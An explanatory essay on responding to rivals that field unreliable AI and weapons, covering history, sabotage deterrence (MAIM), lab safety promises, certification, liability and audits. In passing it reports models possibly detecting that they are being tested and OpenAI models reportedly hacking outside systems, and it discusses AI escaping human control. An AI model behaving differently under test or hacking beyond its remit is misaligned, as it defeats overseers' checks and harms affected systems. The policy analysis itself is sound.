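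The competitor also needs to know who will suffer from the rival's failures. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged correctly that the alarm was false. He later said that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service and that he knew it had faults. If he and his superiors had believed the alarm, a Soviet defect might have killed millions of Americans. Smaller errors can also affect other countries. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that other states may interpret a military system's mistake as a deliberate act.

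The rival's system may also be worse than it looks. If the firm thinks matching would add 30 points to its chance when it would really add 10, it expects to gain $7 million and instead loses $3 million. If it considers the two figures equally likely, matching now is worth $2 million on average. If it could learn the true figure first, it would match at 30 points and wait at 10, which is worth $3.5 million on average. A quick and accurate assessment of the rival is therefore worth up to $1.5 million to the firm.

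A competitor can badly overestimate its rival, as the United States did in the Cold War missile race. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) recounts that in the late 1950s the US Air Force credited the Soviet Union with hundreds of long-range missiles. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. By then the United States had put its first Atlas missiles on alert, although they were slow to fuel and often failed in tests.

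Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up, which passed 1,000 missiles by 1965, to this overestimate. But the United States built most of those missiles after it knew the truth, so the overestimate explains the early hurry better than the final number. A race can also continue without the rival that prompted it. Fear of a German atomic bomb led Albert Einstein to urge President Roosevelt to support nuclear research, and he said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet the United States carried out its first nuclear test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

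Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that Americans may now be overestimating China's determination to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They see little sign of a race to build it in China's public statements or behaviour. They also note that much of the lobbying about a race comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and would profit from policies meant to beat China. The companies could still be right, and China could be hiding a project, but a government deciding whether to lower its standards should seek an estimate from someone who won't profit from the answer.

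Knowing a rival's capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending partly on how much luck affects who wins. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, two sides that learn they are close may both cut safety. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to that model. They find that knowing a rival's capabilities is still dangerous when enmity is high and a small lead almost guarantees victory. When luck matters more, the race is safer if both sides know each other's capabilities than if each knows only its own. In their example, the switch happens roughly where a side has a 65% chance of winning if its lead is a tenth of what it could gain by dropping all its precautions. A lead of a few months seldom wins an AI market outright, so accurate information about rivals probably does more good than harm there.

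The table compares the main responses.

| Response | Works best when | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Match the rival | The prize is still open but will soon close | There are now two unreliable systems |
| Wait and copy | The competitor can catch up before the lead becomes decisive | The rival wins in the meantime |
| Exploit its failures | The failures are predictable and harm mainly the rival | The rival notices and fixes them |
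| Guard against its failures | They also harm others, and protection is cheap | The competitor pays for the rival's carelessness |
| Help it become safer | It is already using the dangerous system | It takes more risks because it feels safer |
| Deter it | Its recklessness is visible and the threat is believable | The threat leads to a conflict |

### Matching only where speed decides

After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the United States hurried to match it. On 6 December an American Vanguard rocket rose about a metre in front of television cameras, fell back and exploded. The US Army put a satellite into orbit with a different rocket eight weeks later. The United States could risk trying early because the failure did little harm beyond embarrassing the country.

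Work's question is harder, because a fast but unreliable weapon may kill its opponent before a slower, more reliable one can fire. Suppose each side has one shot. The rival's machine always fires first and hits 60% of the time, while the slower team hits 90% of the time if it survives. The machine wins 60% of duels and the team wins 36%. The team could automate its own weapon or use decoys. If decoys cut the machine's hit rate to 30%, the team wins 63% of duels and keeps a person in control.

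Some tasks leave no time for a person to decide. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* accepts that ships, bases and vehicles already need automatic defences against incoming missiles, but warns against extending machine control to wider areas of war. A competitor can therefore match its rival's speed in missile defence without automating its decisions about where to attack.

Expecting rivals to be careless can itself lead a competitor to rush. In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence predicted that Russia and China would probably field military AI with less rigorous testing than the United States. It wanted the United States to test thoroughly anyway, and to explain to both countries how an unsafe system could start a conflict by accident. That advice has been harder to give convincingly since the Pentagon cut its own testing office in 2025.

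### La Gloire and Warrior

Nineteenth-century Britain often let other navies introduce new kinds of warship and then outbuilt them. Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for ship design as Surveyor of the Navy, explained in 1858 that a country with so large a fleet had no interest in introducing an expensive invention that would make its existing ships obsolete. But once a foreign power adopted one, he said, Britain had to follow.

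France was then building La Gloire, the first ocean-going ironclad, a wooden ship covered in iron plates. The threat was serious because Britain had only a modest lead in older ships. StrategyPage's *The Great Anglo-French Ironclad Race, 1858-1870* counts 58 British and 49 French wooden steam battleships in 1860. According to HMDB, a database of historical markers, the British government announced in January 1859 an emergency programme to rebuild the navy. That May it ordered HMS Warrior, which entered service in 1861, about a year after La Gloire. Warrior had an iron hull, was faster than La Gloire and displaced more than 9,000 tons, compared with 5,630 for the French ship.

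Britain could follow so quickly because of its industry. It made about four times as much iron as France, and its private shipyards had experience with large iron hulls. French industry could not supply enough iron for a whole fleet of such hulls, and only one of France's first six ironclads had an iron hull.

Waiting is safe if the follower needs less time to respond than the leader needs to turn its invention into a decisive advantage. Suppose a rival would need three years to build enough new ships to win a war. A country that can design and build an answer in two years can watch for a year before starting, but one that needs four years would have to start a year before its rival. Britain also had its wooden fleet, which was still useful while France had only one or two ironclads.

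The policy seemed less safe at the time than it does now. In early 1861 France had 16 ironclads built or on order to Britain's seven, and Britain took most of the decade to establish a clear lead. Warrior also had faults, and *Policy Pitfalls of Great Britain's Early Ironclads* describes how Walker took public and professional criticism of the ship into account in the next designs. Britain did not always wait, either. In the 1840s it ordered several iron frigates, then converted them into troopships after gunnery tests showed that shot could shatter their plates.

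La Gloire was a sound ship, so the case shows how to follow an innovator, not how to respond to one that accepts failures. A follower gains even more when the pioneer's product is faulty. Suppose that matching the rival would still add 30 percentage points to the firm's chance of the prize, but that watching the rival's failures for six months would let the firm prevent three more of its own. Fielding now would then cause 11 extra failures instead of eight. These would cost the firm $27.5 million, slightly more than the $27 million it would gain, so the lessons alone would make waiting the better choice.

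Copying is usually cheaper than pioneering, but an AI company needs enough chips and engineers to do it quickly, much as Britain needed iron and shipyards. A company short of chips or engineers may be unable to catch up even when it knows exactly what its rival did wrong.

### Exploiting failures and guarding against them

A competitor can sometimes defeat an unreliable system with simple tricks. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Scharre recounts an American test in which eight Marines tried to reach a robot designed to detect people. Two somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked up disguised as a fir tree. The robot detected none of them. Engineers had trained it on people walking normally, and an enemy who guessed this could have evaded it without advanced technology.

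A competitor that finds such a fault has to decide when to exploit it. Each use may show the rival what to repair, so an army may save the fault for a battle in which it matters. Waiting is also risky, because the next version of the system may not have the fault. If the fault could also cause an accidental attack, keeping it secret endangers the army that discovered it.

A company can exploit a rival's failures by winning over its disappointed customers, if they can tell the two products apart. After Cruise's accident in 2023, regulators stopped Cruise but let Waymo continue. A disaster that turned the public against all driverless cars would have hurt both companies. A careful firm in such an industry has a reason to publish its safety record before a rival has an accident, because people are more likely to believe it then than afterward.

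A competitor can guard against a rival's failures without the rival's cooperation. Stock exchanges, for example, automatically halt trading when prices move too fast, which limits the damage from anyone's faulty trading program. An army can require confirmation from a second sensor or a senior officer before it responds to an apparent attack by an automated weapon. If the attack is real, people could die because of the delay, so the requirement makes most sense where a mistaken response would be much worse than a late one, as with nuclear weapons.

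States can also arrange ways to explain accidents to each other. AI accidents are difficult to explain because developers often can't say why a system failed. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) therefore argues that states should set up communication procedures before they deploy autonomous weapons. An explanation is more believable if both sides agreed beforehand on what evidence it should include.

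### Sharing the idea of nuclear locks

In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe. A soldier or thief without the code can't set off a locked weapon. That December John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the idea at an arms control conference in Michigan, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would adopt it. The United States kept the designs secret.

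Helping an enemy made sense because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed Americans. The locks also did little to strengthen the Soviet arsenal. They prevented a use that neither government wanted, and each could still fire its weapons on purpose.

The objection is that a government that trusts its locks may spread its weapons among more military units, which is a form of risk compensation. Suppose a state has 100 weapons, and the yearly chance that any one of them is used without authorisation is 1 in 100,000 in a central store and 1 in 10,000 with troops in the field. Locks cut the risk in the field by 80%, to 1 in 50,000, which is still twice the risk in the central store.

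| Where the state keeps its weapons | Yearly risk without locks | Yearly risk with locks |
|---|---|---|
| Already in the field | 1% | 0.2% |
| In store, but moves them to the field once it has locks | 0.1% | 0.2% |

The locks make the world much safer if the weapons are already in the field, but double the risk if they persuade the state to deploy the weapons. By the time of McNaughton's speech, the Soviet Union had sent about a hundred short-range nuclear warheads to Cuba, so it was evidently willing to move weapons abroad without such locks. That was a good reason to share the idea. But American experience gives some support to the objection that locks encourage deployment. They reassured members of Congress who had worried about weapons stationed with allies, and the number of American warheads in Europe rose to about 7,000 by the end of the decade. NATO's plans to use the warheads against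 a Soviet invasion were probably a more important cause of the increase.

The speech's effect is unclear. Soviet engineers later built their own locks, but Soviet leaders had always kept tight control over their warheads and might have wanted locks anyway.

Hardware is harder to share than ideas, partly because a rival may reasonably refuse a device it can't inspect. David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that American officials had considered offering Pakistan locks for its nuclear weapons after the September 2001 attacks and decided against it. Pakistani officials suspected that American devices might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons.

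Rendall and colleagues favour joint research on AI safety, which they think might succeed even where attempts to limit AI development fail. It would make whoever first develops superintelligence more likely to know how to control it. The best things to share are probably those that improve safety without making the rival's product more attractive, such as methods for testing whether a system obeys an order to stop. A technique that makes a model follow instructions better is more awkward to share because it does both.

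A firm can compare what it would gain and lose by sharing a technique that makes its rival's system more reliable. If the rival's failures do $40 million of harm and a tenth of it falls on the firm, sharing a technique that halves the failures saves the firm $2 million. If sharing also lowers the firm's chance of winning a $50 million prize by 5 percentage points, the firm loses an expected $2.5 million, so it is $500,000 worse off. Everyone else would be better off, because sharing prevents $20 million of harm in total.

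### A rival that uses danger as pressure

Some actors may accept failures because the danger frightens their opponents. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling called one form of this "the threat that leaves something to chance". History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* recounts his later example of two climbers arguing while roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can plausibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives in.

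Suppose two states are in a dispute worth $10 billion to each, and a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. A threat to start the war on purpose isn't believable. A step that creates a 0.5% chance of war costs each side $5 billion on average, which is less than the dispute is worth, so a state might take it. Neither should enter a contest in which it expects the total risk of war to exceed 1%. If one side values the outcome at $20 billion, it can tolerate a 2% risk, and it will probably win if the other side knows this.

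Unreliable automated weapons are well suited to threats that rely on the risk of an accidental attack. A state might send armed drone boats that choose their own targets into disputed waters. The boats might fire by mistake on any day, so the state could pressure its rivals without deciding to attack anyone. Because the pressure comes from the boats' failure rate, the state has a reason to leave the fault unrepaired, or even to exaggerate it.

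Nuclear weapons are the extreme case. Rendall and colleagues suggest that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. They cite as a precedent the Soviet "dead hand" system, which was meant to make retaliation possible even if an attack had killed the country's leaders. But the Soviet Union kept the system secret, so it could hardly have frightened other states into making concessions.

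Suppose the drone boats have a 0.1% chance each day of starting the war. If the other state gives way at once, it loses $10 billion. If it holds out for 30 days, the chance of war is about 3%, for an expected loss of $30 billion. If it sends similar boats, the daily risk doubles and the expected loss over 30 days is about $58 billion.

Giving way shows the rival that dangerous weapons win disputes, so although it looks like the cheapest option, it may lead to more demands. If the rival makes four more of the same size, conceding all five costs $50 billion. Holding out the first time would have been better, provided that the rival then stopped. Matching the rival is better than holding out only if it makes the rival withdraw in less than half the time. Both sides may also stay too long. After ten quiet days, one more day still costs only $1 billion in expected losses for a chance at $10 billion,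 so each may stay in the hope that the other will leave the next day.

The threatened state may do better by making an accident less likely. If it could keep its ships out of the boats' range without giving up its claim, and this cut the daily risk to 0.02%, holding out for 30 days would cost about $6 billion, which is less than giving way would cost. This works only if the rival can't occupy the waters the ships have left.

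### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed deterring dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built an AI that might dominate the world or escape human control. Each would threaten to disrupt the other's project, so both would hold back. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear deterrence of the Cold War.

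*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that such threats could become the default relationship between states. It describes a range of possible escalating actions, from cyberattacks and tampering with a model to, in extreme cases, destroying data centres or chip factories.

Critics doubt that AI projects meet the conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while AI improves in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. A state might also hide its project, copy it to other data centres, or rebuild after an attack. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) likewise argues that a rival's progress would be harder to observe than the proposal assumes.

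The threat may also be a bluff. Suppose a rival's success would cost a state $1 trillion and sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it, for an expected benefit of $500 billion. If sabotage also carries a 10% chance of a war costing $10 trillion, its expected cost is $1 trillion, and the rival has little reason to believe the threat. If the chance of war is 2%, the expected cost falls to $200 billion and the threat becomes believable. A quiet cyberattack is a more believable threat than a missile strike because it is less likely to start a war, but it is probably also less likely to stop the project for long.

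*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* concludes that the basic threat "just isn't credible". Its author had earlier criticised the proposal with two colleagues from the research organisation RAND. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless. But they think either might take the risk if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

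Defenders of MAIM answered some of these points in replies to Wildeford and Delaney. They proposed a clearer red line, a project in which thousands of AIs do fully automated AI research. Such a project would probably take months, giving other states time to notice and disrupt it. They also count stealing a model as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap that makes the leader dangerous. The red line is still unclear, because AI agents already do much of the engineering at AI companies and no obvious event marks when research becomes fully automated.

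Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that powerful states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, so it is better to make those threats part of a stable arrangement. This is the best argument for their proposal, because discussing red lines in advance could make sabotage less dangerous even if states never fully trusted the threats. *The Jackpot Jinx or Why Superintelligence Strategy Is Wrong* argues instead that the threats would never settle into a stable balance and would make miscalculation more likely.

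MAIM has another weakness as a response to a rival that accepts more failures. Outsiders can see a large data centre more easily than whether its owner tests its models properly, so the threat of attack falls mainly on powerful projects, whether careful or careless. A developer that expects an attack also has a reason to hide its work or finish it sooner, and both leave less room for testing. The threat would reward caution only if a developer could show its rivals that it was being careful and they then left its project alone.

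## What rules and agreements can remove the advantage of fielding early?

A rule can make early fielding less attractive by reducing the benefit of being first or by making the deployer bear more of the loss. It can also let rivals see what the others are doing, so that nobody rushes just because they suspect others are. In the 2020 vaccine race, most competitors did not release their vaccines early.

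### Sputnik V and the vaccine makers' pledge

On 11 August 2020 Russia became the first country to register a Covid-19 vaccine for civilian use, which officials named Sputnik V after the Soviet satellite. Its developer, the Gamaleya Institute, had tested it on 76 people and had not begun the large trial needed to show whether it prevented disease.

On 8 September the heads of nine Western companies, including Pfizer, Moderna and AstraZeneca, pledged to seek approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccine was safe and effective. They were probably thinking more of President Trump, who wanted a vaccine before the November election, than of Russia. In a poll that month by KFF, an American health research group, 62% of respondents worried that political pressure would make the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rush to approve a vaccine.

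The companies gave up little by making the pledge, because they could not sell a vaccine in the United States or Europe without a regulator's consent. In October the FDA told them to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose. The companies also needed public trust, since governments would have little use for a vaccine that people refused. Demand was so large that several companies could expect to sell all they made, so a company could still earn a good profit if it came second.

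Control over market access held back the makers of Covid-19 vaccines. Fear of lawsuits explains almost none of this restraint, because American law shielded them from nearly all injury claims and so left them liable for almost none of the loss.

Russia gained publicity and early orders, and about 70 countries eventually authorised Sputnik V. But Moscow began mass vaccination on 5 December 2020, only three days before Britain, so Russia's four-month lead had almost disappeared. Interim results in *The Lancet* in February 2021 put the vaccine's efficacy at 91.6%, although some scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data.

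In a poll that month by the Levada Center, an independent pollster, 62% of Russians were still unwilling to take Sputnik V. By the end of June about one Russian in eight was fully vaccinated, compared with nearly half of Americans. Neither the World Health Organization nor the EU's medicines regulator ever approved the vaccine. The early registration was only one cause of these problems. Russians already distrusted their health authorities, the factories fell behind on deliveries, and inspectors found faults at one plant.

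Russia accepted the risk of a vaccine whose failure rate it didn't know, and was lucky that it worked. Being first still gained Russia little, because the most valuable markets stayed closed.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

American AI companies make promises too, but they don't need a regulator's approval for their models before selling them. A company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't, so some of the promises now depend on what rivals do.

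In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

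Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, but in February 2026 it removed its unilateral commitments to pause. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors raced ahead.

One argument for promising to wait only if rivals also wait is that a careful company that falls behind lets careless ones lead. Another is that an unconditional promise can weaken a rival's restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm holds back partly because its rival would speed up in response, and a firm that promises to wait whatever happens removes that reason for its rival to hold back.

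How much harm a second careless release adds depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each careless release carries a 10% chance of disaster. If the danger is that criminals will misuse the model, a second model with the same abilities may add almost nothing, because the criminals already have the first. If the danger comes from each model's own behaviour and the risks are independent, the second release raises the chance from 10% to 19%. Harm from ordinary errors also adds up, because each company's errors harm its own users. A rival's carelessness is therefore a fair reason to relax some safeguards against misuse, but a poor reason to release a system that fails often.

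Conditional promises are also vulnerable to mistakes. If three companies each have an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly concluding that a rival has dropped its safeguards, there is a 27% chance that at least one will make that mistake in a given year. If that company then lowers its own safeguards, the other two have a real reason to lower theirs. OpenAI decides for itself whether its conditions are met, and it profits from deciding that they are. The clause would be safer if an outside evaluator made that judgement and if OpenAI had to restore its safeguards once the rival did.

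### Certification before market access

A regulator that keeps untested products off the market removes most of the reward for finishing early. In the preemption example, competition for a $30 million prize leads to fielding six months early. Suppose a regulator lets no firm field more than three months early, and luck decides which firm gets in first. The total harm then falls from $60 million to $30 million. The firms also gain, because each expects to earn nothing without the rule and has an even chance of earning $15 million with it. Firms may therefore sincerely ask for a rule that forbids what they are all doing.

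A regulator would make release depend on meeting a reliability standard rather than on a date, so firms would compete to become reliable first. In June 2026 Amodei called for binding rules modelled on those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, including technical testing of the most advanced models.

Aviation also shows how a race can weaken certification. Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, after its customers had begun ordering a more efficient Airbus. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work. According to a 2020 report by the House Transportation Committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when the aircraft's new flight-control software activated wrongly, and found the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this. The software contributed to two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people. A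 certifier of AI would depend on the developer even more, because the developer knows the model best and the model may detect that it is being tested.

The EU has come closest to controlling market access for AI. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not approve these models before release, so a company can still launch one and dispute the Commission's objections afterwards. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, which might be less than an early launch is worth, but losing the European market would do the company far more harm.

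The United States relies on early access. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an executive order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set 90 days. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the order as part of a more cautious American stance. Early access lets defenders repair weaknesses that a model could exploit, but it doesn't by itself keep an unreliable model off the market.

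Governments can also act as demanding buyers, as they did with vaccines, by refusing to buy AI that has not passed certain tests. This can't keep unreliable systems out if nobody yet knows how to run the tests. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that such a purchasing rule, like the framework's audits and risk evaluations, depends on prerequisites that the proposal does not state.

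### A common limit on speed

Certification delays the release of a finished product, while a limit on development would also slow the race to build the next one. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wrote that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

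Amodei published a plan for pacing AI development in September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed that development needed to slow. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Amodei wants companies in democratic countries to agree, with their governments' help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He thinks the easiest agreement to reach with authoritarian governments would be a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a "speed limit" on self-improving AI would be harder still.

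Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage. That is true if rivals slow down too, or if the leader is far enough ahead. If a rival doesn't slow down, even a modest slowdown by the leader will eventually erase a lead of a few months.

A mild limit lowers risk much more when every lab adopts it. If all three labs in Gan's illustrative model spent only 10% of their computing power on making AI more capable, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 52%. If only one lab did, the chance would fall to 68%. This helps explain why companies that favour pacing keep racing in the meantime.

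Open publication would also remove the advantage of fielding early. If every lab in Gan's model published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace that is best for them as a group. Real labs publish late and keep some research private, and rivals abroad can read what they publish. Full openness would also give dangerous abilities to anyone who wanted them.

The companies' behaviour gives mixed evidence of how serious they are. OpenAI postponed its stock market flotation until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), but it was reportedly still seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) describes policymakers' reactions to the plan as mixed. No government has set a limit on the pace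 of development.

### Liability for failures

Liability increases the deployer's share of the loss. The firm in the invented example would wait if the law made it compensate every victim in full.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care. In a race, a company may reply that all its competitors release systems with similar faults. American courts don't have to accept this defense. In 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs lacked working radios that would have picked up the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand ruled that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

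Strict liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the company was careful. A revised EU directive applies this rule to software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, such as money lost by following a chatbot's bad investment advice. Courts can presume a defect when technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove.

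Strict liability also avoids giving companies a reason to test less. If a company pays more when it knew about a fault, every test it runs may produce evidence against it. Under strict liability, it pays whether or not it knew, so finding the fault early can only save it money.

Victims have to notice the harm before they can sue. If only one in five discovers an AI system's mistake and can prove it, a company that fully compensates those victims bears only 20% of the harm. Courts could multiply the damages by five, but they seldom increase damages this way. A company also can't pay more than it owns, so some proposals would require developers to carry insurance.

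Too much liability can delay systems that would save lives. A driverless taxi company must pay when its cars kill someone, but nobody pays it for the deaths its cars prevent. If it must pay for all of the harm and receives only part of the benefit, it may wait too long to field its cars.

### The White House accord and its auditors

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). "Super intelligence" is his administration's new term for AI. Each company is to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An outside auditor and an independent board committee then oversee them. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though Trump called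 it morally binding. Anthropic's Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

The White House task force that follows up the accord has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*), but it has still obtained dates from the six labs. In early December they agreed to form their internal teams and hire their auditors by 31 December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are to have minimum standards for their technical controls by the end of January and aim to hold a first board review by then, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

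The accord does not limit speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged, but its audits might lead labs to do more safety work. In the model, if every lab used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, even though the labs would also shift more computing power into making AI more capable. Limiting capability research to 10% would lower the chance only slightly more. Combining the 25% safety share with a common rule on speed would lower it to about 4%.

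Audits that increased safety work fivefold would therefore be well worth having, but the accord doesn't require companies to increase safety work or publish audit results. If rivals could see the results quickly, audits might help more than they do in Gan's model, because firms that can observe one another find it easier to hold back together.

What auditors report depends partly on who pays them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. When factories chose and paid their own auditors, as was usual, the auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particulate pollution. The true figure was 59%. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a common fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely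 that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. Under the accord, AI companies hire their own auditors, and assigning auditors from a common pool instead would be a cheap improvement.

### Evaluators and incident reports

Evaluators who work inside a company can see models before release. Anthropic has given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) says the company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's agreements with four organisations. OpenAI may ask them to delay publication.

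These arrangements can discourage a company from releasing a system that its evaluators know to be faulty. They do less to reassure rivals, especially if reports come out after the launch. An evaluator could help more by promptly telling every participating company whether each had kept to an agreed standard, without revealing how anyone's models work. METR has staff at both companies and might be able to do this, but a company can end an arrangement it entered voluntarily.

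Incident reports let others learn from a failure without repeating it. They also reduce the advantage of fielding first, because later entrants learn some of what the first developer learned from its users. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not punish them. The FAA usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

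According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and the White House task force told companies in October to report theirs. The Institute for Progress wants Congress to legislate incident reporting and whistleblower protection together. This makes sense because a rule that covered only completed incidents would miss earlier internal warnings. Basu relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

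Failure reports can mislead, because a company that looks harder for failures may appear to have more of them. Regulators could reduce this problem by also collecting figures on how much each system is used, and by penalising companies more heavily for concealing an incident than for the incident itself.

### Confidence-building between armed forces

Few of these measures restrain armies. An army doesn't need a regulator's permission to enter a war, American law bars claims against the government over its forces' combat activities in wartime, and the EU's AI Act exempts military systems. Proposals for armed forces therefore focus on what rivals can see and on preventing accidents from starting wars.

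*AI and International Stability* (Horowitz and Scharre, 2021) suggests several confidence-building measures, meaning steps that reduce mistrust without limiting the number of weapons. States could explain how they test AI, mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, and keep them out of sensitive areas. They could also agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near each other. The model is the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which the American and Soviet navies agreed, without reducing their fleets, to stop dangerous manoeuvres such as simulated attacks and to meet every year to discuss violations.

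States have made general promises more readily than detailed ones. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a declaration on responsible use, but the United States and China did not.

Compliance with a treaty requiring reliable software would be very hard to verify. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues note, and assessments of what it can do are often wrong. Reliability is harder to observe than the number of systems. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon misidentifies fewer than one target in a thousand, a state would need about 3,000 trials without an error. Foreign inspectors would have to confirm that the trials were realistic and that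 the weapons in service ran the same software, and a single update could make the results obsolete.

Opening AI systems to inspection also reveals their weaknesses to rival militaries. Inspectors who watch a targeting system fail in fog learn when to attack it, so an army with a poor system has the strongest reason to keep them out.

A state could instead give a rival a digital fingerprint of its software, a short code that is calculated from the program and changes if anyone alters the program. After an accident, the state could show investigators the program and prove that it was the registered version. The fingerprint doesn't reveal how the software works, but it also doesn't prove that the software is good or that the weapon was running it.

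Rules about behaviour are easier to check. Radar can show whether an armed drone has entered a forbidden zone, whatever software is guiding it. A ban on entering certain zones would not stop an army from fielding an unreliable drone early, but it would keep some of the drone's failures away from places where they could start a war.

### Protecting incumbents and helping rule-breakers

Safety rules can protect the companies that are already ahead. A $20 million certificate is a minor expense for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but it would take 40% of the revenue of a company with $50 million. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching the American market each year fell by more than half after Congress began requiring proof that new drugs worked. Other researchers attributed part of the decline to a shortage of good ideas, since fewer new drugs appeared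 in other countries too.

Nolan reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) that critics fear the government's unpublished testing framework may give some companies a head start. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish it. Publishing the framework would help smaller companies prepare. Regulators could also exempt models below a certain level of capability from testing, or pay for the tests.

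An agreement among rivals to slow down resembles a cartel. In the preemption example, delay makes the firms richer whether or not it helps anyone else. Gan notes that the accord's regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and distinguishes agreements about safety and the pace of research from agreements about prices. Companies that set a limit in private have a weaker claim to be serving the public than a government that sets one after weighing the harm avoided against the value of earlier products.

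The other common objection is that rules give an advantage to whoever ignores them. This objection is weaker when a rule covers all competitors. Chinese and American companies must follow European rules when they sell in Europe, so the rules don't put European rivals at a disadvantage there. But anyone can download an open-weight model from a developer that ignores the rules, and the White House accord doesn't cover Amazon or any Chinese developer.

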